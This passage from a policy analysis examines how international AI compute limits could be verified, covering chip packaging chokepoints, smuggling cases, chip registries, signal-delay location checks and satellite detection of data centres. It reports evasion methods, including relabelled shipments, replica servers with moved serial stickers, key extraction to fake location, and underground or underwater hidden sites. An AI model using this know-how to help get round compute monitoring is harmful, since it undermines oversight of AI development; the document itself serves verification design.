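Inspectors need to see the rejects, as they do at a fab, and also count unfinished work. At 70,000 wafers a month and eight weeks per chip, about 130,000 wafers would be between packaging and final testing at any moment, and a count of finished chips would miss them. Finished chips can also go unsold for a long time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, most of them probably intended for China.

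### Required parties

| Measure | Firms | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Count AI packages on CoWoS lines | TSMC and any firm that does part of the work for it | Taiwan |
| Compare packages with HBM deliveries | The same, plus SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, and other hosts of Micron's factories |
| Include packages from competing suppliers | Intel, ASE, Amkor and Samsung as well | The hosts of their plants |
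| Refuse HBM or packaging to a buyer | The same memory makers and packagers | The United States, with help from Taiwan and South Korea to enforce it |
| Count packages made in China | Chinese packagers and memory makers | China |

If fabs are already monitored, monitoring packaging too requires agreement from few new parties, because TSMC and Taiwan have to agree to both. Inspectors would then learn how many chips exist and how fast they are. Adding HBM requires agreement from South Korea and all three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. South Korea's government is the most able to block this measure, because SK Hynix and Samsung are based there.

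Chip designers don't run the packaging plants, but their contracts may restrict what a packager can disclose. The number and arrangement of dies in an unreleased product are trade secrets, and weekly output figures would reveal a company's sales before it reported them. Inspectors could keep the model names on site and share only the number of chips and their total computing power in H100-equivalents. Designers would probably accept this more readily than an inspection of their circuit designs.

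### Will packaging remain a chokepoint?

Other companies want part of TSMC's packaging business. Intel offers a method that joins neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large wired layer beneath them all. ASE carries out some packaging steps for TSMC and also sells its own advanced packaging. Amkor agreed in 2024 to work with TSMC on packaging in Arizona. Samsung can supply the processor die, the memory and the package on its own.

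Suppose TSMC has capacity for 100,000 wafers a month, Intel and ASE each add the equivalent of 10,000, and Amkor adds 5,000. TSMC's share would fall to 80%, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would still be about 0.65, the same concentration as about 1.5 equal firms. A monitor that covered only TSMC would miss a fifth of the output. Covering the other three firms as well would include the rest, but it would require more agreements, including with countries that host only a packaging plant.

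These newcomers have little effect on restriction as long as they follow US rules. Intel, ASE, Amkor and Samsung are all on BIS's list of approved packagers, so they should also refuse a customer that TSMC turned away for legal reasons. Competition would matter mainly if TSMC refused a customer on its own initiative or if Taiwan's plants had to close.

Chinese packagers such as JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics are a more serious problem, because no agreement among the other suppliers would cover their output. Packaging is also easier to copy than leading-edge fabrication. The wiring in a CoWoS wafer is coarse by a modern fab's standards, and older lithography machines can print it. The difficult part is joining large dies and several memory stacks without ruining too many, but a government that cares little about cost could tolerate heavy losses.

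A hidden packaging line could also be much smaller than a hidden fab. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take 2,600 H100-class chips. At 30 chips per wafer, that is 87 wafers, less than an hour of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025. The operators would first have to obtain the dies and about 13,000 HBM stacks. For the example packager that received 5.1 million stacks, 13,000 would be about 0.25% of deliveries, so the memory accounts would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent to reveal the loss.

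HBM may remain a chokepoint for longer than CoWoS. A new supplier has to make advanced memory dies and learn to stack them, and every company that packages AI chips of the usual design needs HBM. Chinese memory makers are the most likely to weaken this chokepoint. Designers could also avoid HBM by using slower memory or, like Cerebras, by putting memory on the processor. Inspectors would then have to recognise AI chips by their tested performance.

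## Assessing chip sales, server assembly and shipping

Several firms buy, mount, store and carry a finished AI chip between the packaging plant and the data centre, usually across at least one border. Nearly all of them keep records, but each seller knows only its own customer and must rely on that customer to say where the chip goes next.

### Who handles a chip after packaging

| Step | Records | Where custody becomes unclear |
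|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Model, serial number and direct buyer of each chip | Many chips go to server builders, who deal with the final customer |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, purchase order, delivery address, the buyer's written promises | The named end user may be a front |
| Distributor or reseller | Invoices and stock lists | Small firms can resell quietly and then close |
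| Freight forwarder | Packing list, weight, collection and delivery receipts | Staff handle closed boxes and may repack them |
| Customs | Declared goods, value, sender and destination | A re-export starts a new set of papers in another country |

When chips go missing, it is usually after the first legal import. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research group, describes the common pattern. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

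Chip designers and server builders can stop a sale if they check the buyer first. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. One defendant signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. During a compliance review, the server builder noticed that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. Other checks have been much quicker. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

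### Diversion cases from 2025 and 2026

US prosecutors have described several schemes in detail. Most of what follows is allegation, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

The largest case involves servers from a US manufacturer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of them in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before US government inspectors visited, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto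 the replicas. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* identifies one defendant as a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro, and reports that he pleaded not guilty.

A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Prosecutors also charged two other men, alleging that workers for one of them replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

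Greg Lui, a Californian server dealer, was arrested in October 2026 over shipments worth more than $300 million. The indictment relies on bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In one order, Lui bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and the packing list listed Kuala Lumpur as their destination. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

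Smaller schemes have used less plausible fronts. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida company, Janford Realtor, that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say it helped send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand before law enforcement stopped two further exports. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that nine people were indicted in Taiwan in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

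Journalists uncovered the most recent large case. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had earlier claimed that such a rack was too big and heavy to smuggle easily. Lowyat.NET's *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* reports that Bloomberg found the system's serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. The Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte matched those numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. Washington had blacklisted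 Megaspeed the week before Gigabyte's statement. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg did not establish that it had diverted the system.

As with TSMC's dies for Huawei, the manufacturer's records identified the hardware but did not reveal the diversion, which was discovered about a year after the sale. Outside records helped more. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of assets used to raise finance, much of it listed at the same data centre. Lenders want to know exactly what they are lending against, so their files can also serve as a record of chips. Reuters also used commercial trade data, which showed that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including Gigabyte's server unit.

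### How many chips are smuggled

The cases give only a rough minimum for the number of chips. In the Lui order, a server cost about $280,000, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. The three largest cases involved $510 million, $160 million and $300 million, about $970 million in total, which would buy about 28,000 chips at that price. Some of those exports were only attempted, and most of the figures are untested in court. But the $510 million covers only a few weeks of a much longer alleged scheme, and nobody knows how many schemes remain undiscovered.

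Broader estimates are higher. The Atlantic Council, a US research organisation, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 high-performance GPUs into China in 2024. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China secretly in three months. At $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, that would be 20,000 to 29,000 chips, or roughly 80,000 to 115,000 a year if the rate held. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different chip models, so their rough agreement only weakly supports either one. The annual number could plausibly range from a few tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand.

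Even the lower end of that range matters for verification. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in FP16 at 50% utilisation, nearly eight times the EU's higher threshold, and 140,000 could perform 5.4 × 10^26. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so most will never work together, but one large buyer would need only a small share of the total to exceed that threshold.

### How a chip registry would work

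A chip registry is a database of who holds each AI chip and where. It would extend the chip balance from the factory to the owner, much as Shavit's proposed directory of owners would. A working version needs four things:

1. An identity for each chip. At final testing, the manufacturer records the serial number and a public key. The matching private key stays inside the chip, which can use it to sign messages.
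2. Transfer notices, like those for nuclear exports. The seller reports the buyer, destination and expected arrival date in advance, and remains responsible until the buyer confirms receipt.
3. Notices of other changes. Owners report when a chip moves to another site, goes for repair or breaks, and they keep broken chips until someone has verified their destruction.
4. Periodic checks. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the owner to produce them.

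Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and they check n at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 300. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner sold only 30, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 1,000 chips to raise it back to 95%.

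The replica servers show that inspectors have to test the chips themselves, because someone can move a sticker from one box to another. Inspectors should send each sampled chip a random number and check the signature it returns, which a replica can't produce without a working chip. They also need to confirm that the reply comes from the machine in front of them, because a hidden cable could connect it to a real chip elsewhere.

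The cost per chip depends mostly on how many chips an owner has. An owner of 10,000 chips who employs one person at $150,000 a year to file notices and assist inspectors would pay $15 per chip each year, or 0.04% of a $35,000 purchase price. An owner of 16 chips who spends 40 hours a year on the same tasks, at $75 an hour, would pay about $188 per chip, or 0.5%. Exempting small owners would save them this expense, but under a strict limit 16 H100s are enough for a forbidden run.

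Large owners might worry more about secrecy. A competitor who saw a list of recent deliveries would know how much computing power a company was about to add. The registry could keep owners' names confidential and publish only national totals. Resale would also become slower, particularly if the buyer's country had not joined.

A registry needs the cooperation of the chip designers, the main server builders and every government that has to require owners to report. Designers can register each new chip before selling it, so the first entry is relatively easy to get. Later entries depend on resellers and owners, some of whom want to avoid detection. If the Chinese government did not take part, the registry would also omit chips from Chinese designers.

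### Location verification by signal delay

Inspectors can visit only so many places, so researchers have proposed asking chips to prove remotely roughly where they are. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. The verifier sets up a server at a known place near the declared data centre. This is the landmark.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
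3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
5. The verifier calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in air or empty space. Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore, and the chip's reply to a signal from the landmark arrives 6 milliseconds after the signal was sent. Over fibre, the signal can have covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds over fibre.

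| Reply time | Maximum distance over fibre | Maximum distance at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 38 ms | 3,800 km | 5,700 km |

A cautious verifier would use the last column, since a smuggler might have a radio link. The 6-millisecond reply still rules out Shanghai, but it doesn't show that the chip is in the declared building, or even in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within range. Replies to several landmarks would narrow the area. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip that answers in 40 milliseconds could be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network.

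The result can be trusted only under certain conditions. Scher and Thiergart point out that the most important is that nobody can extract the chip's private key. A smuggler who moved the chip to Shanghai could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the challenge, but the detour would add more than 30 milliseconds. If the smuggler had the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the reply itself, and the chip would appear never to have moved. A small trader probably couldn't extract a key from a modern processor, but a government laboratory might.

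The random number must also be unpredictable, or someone could prepare the answer in advance, and the verifier must be sure where the landmark is. Signing must be quick, because every millisecond it takes adds 100 kilometres to the fibre estimate unless the verifier can safely subtract that time. Somebody must also follow up when a chip stops answering, since a smuggler can unplug it.

GPS is a poor alternative because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Measuring signal delay also reveals less about the owner, since it gives only a general area and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. IAPS estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so existing cloud sites might be enough.

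### What Nvidia offers in 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a commercial version. It began in 2025 as an optional service for managing large numbers of GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

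The owner installs a program on each server that sends Nvidia measurements such as temperature, power use and errors. According to Nvidia's technical description, the chip also signs evidence about its own state, and a free Nvidia service checks daily or on demand that the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration. This signed check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H100s and H200s involved in most of the US smuggling cases.

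The identity check is better documented than the location check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how this works or how precise it is. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. Because Nvidia runs the service, a foreign government would have to trust Nvidia's account of the results. A treaty would need landmarks and signature checks that both sides could test.

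### The Chip Security Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eastland reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Like the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act is due to go into the pending defence bill. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

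The draft leaves open how firms should track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as acceptable methods. The act's usefulness for verification could depend on this choice. Smugglers have already been forging written attestations, so a rule that accepted them alone would add little.

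Industry has raised several objections:

- Security. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). Transformer replies that neither the act nor signal-delay checks require them. The reply seems right, although any new software that communicates with a chip still needs careful security testing.
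- Feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia's own announcement in November makes the objection harder to sustain, at least for its newer chips.
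- Time. The bill as introduced allowed 180 days, whereas major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters answer that the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's processors and that IAPS thinks a software update could take as little as six months. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 with that deadline intact, it would fall on 18 June 2027.
- Trust. Foreign customers may avoid chips that report to Washington and buy from Huawei instead. This is the hardest objection to answer, because it depends on how customers feel about tracking and not on what the software does. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. For now, Huawei's lower quality and limited supply leave most customers little choice.

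### Licences for shipments to five countries

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets countries where diverted chips have often changed hands. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Transfers within those countries also need a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the Commerce Department can add other countries.

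BIS will decide applications case by case, considering each country's export controls and its cooperation with the United States (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Assembling the chips into servers in another country doesn't avoid the requirement. Shipments already on their way when the rule was published can go ahead if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to all the listed countries except Brazil (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*).

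The exporter needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but must then report the shipments to BIS each month. Smugglers might try to exploit this exemption by having an American firm, like the Houston company or Janford Realtor, open a Malaysian subsidiary. The monthly reports would at least give investigators a name and a date to start from.

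The rule closes a gap in the earlier records. When Lui allegedly claimed that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, the sales needed no licence, so BIS had no application to examine. Now a seller must identify the end user to the government before the goods leave. The named end user can still be false, and smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list, so the value of a licence depends on checks after delivery. According to the Atlantic Council, BIS had only one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025.

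The host governments could make up for some of that shortage. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies are buying its GPUs so that Malaysia can help prevent unauthorised re-exports. His request suggests that Malaysia's government doesn't have a complete list. If Nvidia and the server builders shared their delivery records, Malaysian officials could visit the buyers and compare the records with customs declarations.

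## Assessing data centres as sites to find and inspect

A verifier who wants to know what chips are doing has to check the data centre that holds them, because that is the only place anyone can measure how long the chips run and how heavily they are used. A state can look for data centres in another state without asking its government, by using satellite images, published permits and informants. To enter one, inspectors need permission from the host government and the operator, and often from the separate companies that own and use the chips.

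### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images:

- cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top;
- backup generators, lined up in rows beside the building;
- an electrical substation, which in China is often under a roof, although the cables leaving it remain visible.

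Researchers usually know roughly where to look before they buy images. For example, Epoch AI's staff learned from press reports that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Local permits also help, since operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and it lists the number of generators and their capacity.

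Finding a data centre without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and better for following their construction. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set of images covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, not including the cost of analysing them.

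Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

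The method also works in countries that don't invite inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Analysts concluded that the first building was operating by June 2025 because it looked complete and its moving fans had left coloured smears in the image. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The power estimate rests largely on visible equipment, but the chip estimate also depends on which Huawei models are inside and how full the racks are, which satellite images don't show.

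Outside images can also show whether a company's statements are true. The Federation of American Scientists checked an April 2025 announcement that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from the same month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. In Memphis, xAI had sought permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35. The company removed the extra ones after public complaints. A verifier could check a state's declarations about new sites in the same way, at least for the outdoor parts.

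### Detection by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how well such methods work as facilities get smaller. The table gives their ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and how much training each site could do in 90 days in FP16 at 50% utilisation.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Training in 90 days | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
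| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Work | Work | Work partly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Fail | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Cooling explains most of the decline. A 10 MW facility needs cooling towers or large chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

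Electricity records become less useful for a similar reason. AI data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes them from most offices and shops but not from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use far more than 10 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. If 1% of a million such customers looked suspicious, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. The real error rate is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms.

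The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes mainly from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a failure rate. A classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

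This uncertain range matters because the 2,600 H100s that could reach the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 2.6 MW, less than the largest site the classifier missed. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would need 260,000 H100s and 260 MW, which would be hard to overlook. Satellites are therefore a good way to check for violations of the loosest proposed limits, but not the strictest.

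Less efficient chips make a site easier to find because they draw more power for the same computation. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger needs about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, so a 10^25 FLOP run on similar hardware would draw about 5.5 MW. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold about 2.6 times as much computing capacity after two years.

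### Deliberate concealment

All the ratings in the table get worse if the operator is hiding the site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000 or below. An operator can avoid the power company's records by generating electricity on site. Intercepting communications may not help, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Sensors that pick up vibrations or noise from cooling equipment must be nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

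A state that wanted to hide a data centre could put it in a mine, give it its own power supply and pass off the construction as mining. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could also run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but only under demanding conditions. An underwater site would be easiest to detect before it was finished, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A completed site would be much harder to find, though maintenance trips might reveal it. Underground sites seem the likelier choice because they are easier to maintain and their construction is easier to disguise.

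Builders, technicians and suppliers might also reveal a hidden site, and a large site needs more of them than a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain untraced, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The largest would probably be far smaller, since one party is unlikely to hold all of those chips.

### How much open research has located

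Researchers have been much better at working out who owns AI chips than where they are. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, 78% of chips had a known owner, but only 15% were in an identified facility.

The location figure has since risen. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In September, the figure was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The 46% and the 15% aren't directly comparable, because the 46% is a share of computing capacity and the 15% is a share of chips. A site full of new, fast chips adds more to the share of capacity than to the share of chips.

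Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It has less information on sites that are below 100 MW or in places where local governments don't put permits online. A government with more staff, its own satellites and the power to demand records could presumably find much more.

The ownership figures come from a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip companies' reported revenue and analysts' sales estimates, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements and reports of large purchases. This has several limitations for a verifier:

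- When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI attributes them to the cloud company that owns them.
- A chip company may record a sale when it delivers to a server builder, weeks or months before the chips start work.
- The estimate for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips.
- A company based in one country may keep its chips in another.

An inspector could use these figures to decide which companies to question and roughly how many chips each should be able to account for. If a cloud company appeared to own 500,000 chips but declared sites holding only 400,000, the inspector would ask about the other 100,000.

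### What inspectors could establish on site

Some forms of inspection could begin almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues describe further methods that could show what the chips are doing. Each exposes something the operator might want to keep private:

| Method | What it can establish | What it could expose |
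|---|---|---|
| Count chips and test a sample | How many chips are present, and which models | The operator's total capacity and the layout of its halls |
| Put cameras at the exits | Whether chips leave | Movements of staff and deliveries |
| Measure power use | How busy the chips are | When the operator runs its largest jobs |
| Tap the network between chips | Whether traffic matches the declared job | Models, data and code, unless the device keeps them sealed |
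| Re-run part of a declared job | Whether the job produced the declared result | Code, training data and a copy of the model |
| Interview staff | Undeclared jobs, rooms or chips | Anything the staff know |

Re-running part of a declared training run gives the most direct evidence about it. The operator keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier picks a stretch of training between two saved copies, repeats it on other chips and checks that the result matches the later copy. Because the verifier picks the stretch afterwards, the operator can't prepare only the parts that will be tested.

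The repetition has to happen somewhere both sides trust, because a leading model can be worth billions of dollars and has military uses. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose. Researchers still need reliable ways to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass the test while hiding another job.

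A match shows that the declared job took place, but not that it was the only one. Power sensors help reveal other jobs by letting the verifier compare the measured power with an estimate of what the declared work should have used. Network taps provide a separate check, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. A tap could analyse the traffic inside a sealed device and report only whether it matched the declaration. The inspected party would first have to check that the device couldn't leak secrets, and the verifier would have to check that it couldn't be made to give a false report.

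The result is an account of chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and inspectors can confirm the use of 21 million. The unconfirmed 600,000 could perform about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in FP16 at 50% utilisation. That would just exceed the limit in the strictest proposed ban, but it is only about a tenth of the EU's higher threshold.

This kind of accounting gets harder as sites grow, so the largest sites, which are the easiest to find, need the most precise inspection. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors there could account for only 95% of the work, the remaining 5% would equal the output of about 74,000 H100s. In 90 days, those could perform 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, 28 times the EU's higher threshold.

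Software can also sort jobs into training and other work by their power use, network traffic and similar measurements. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training in cloud data centres whose users were not trying to evade detection. Even a 5% error rate could produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs, the classifier would wrongly flag about 50 of the others. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifier performs against users who disguise their work.

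Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid much of this analysis. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and switches regularly but wouldn't need to see any code. But the operator would also be unable to carry out large permitted training runs there.

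The monitoring devices are still immature, but interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation, as Baker and colleagues point out. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for immature technology. An inspector who may read the code and walk into any room doesn't need a sophisticated sensor, but few operators would give a rival state's inspectors that much access.

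A host government can refuse entry, but the refusal may be informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site they find suspicious. A satellite image of unexplained cooling towers would be a typical reason to ask for one.

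### Tracking chips or tracking data centres

Scher and Thiergart think a verification system should concentrate on chips. They first argue that a state could hide the data centres that matter. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could connect several such clusters for one training run. This argument is convincing for strict limits, since nobody has shown that satellites can find data centres drawing as little as 6 MW. It is weaker for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a state would need more than 50 of those clusters to exceed it in 90 days.

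They also argue that data centres are too broad a target. In 2024 more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so a rule covering every site above 5 MW would require inspections of many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. AI's share has probably grown since then. Inspectors could also skip many ordinary sites, because the cooling equipment there is too small for large numbers of AI chips. Tracking chips doesn't avoid the problem of secret facilities, since a chip delivered to a military data centre still has to be counted there.

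The argument that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor holds for new chips from the main suppliers, but not for existing chips or Chinese-made ones.

The main reason to start with large sites is speed. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, by its central estimate. Four teams of inspectors, each spending two weeks at a site, could visit all of them in a year. The five largest together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents and are all in the United States, so a single government could open them to inspection. Monitoring new chips would take longer to cover a comparable share of the world's stock.

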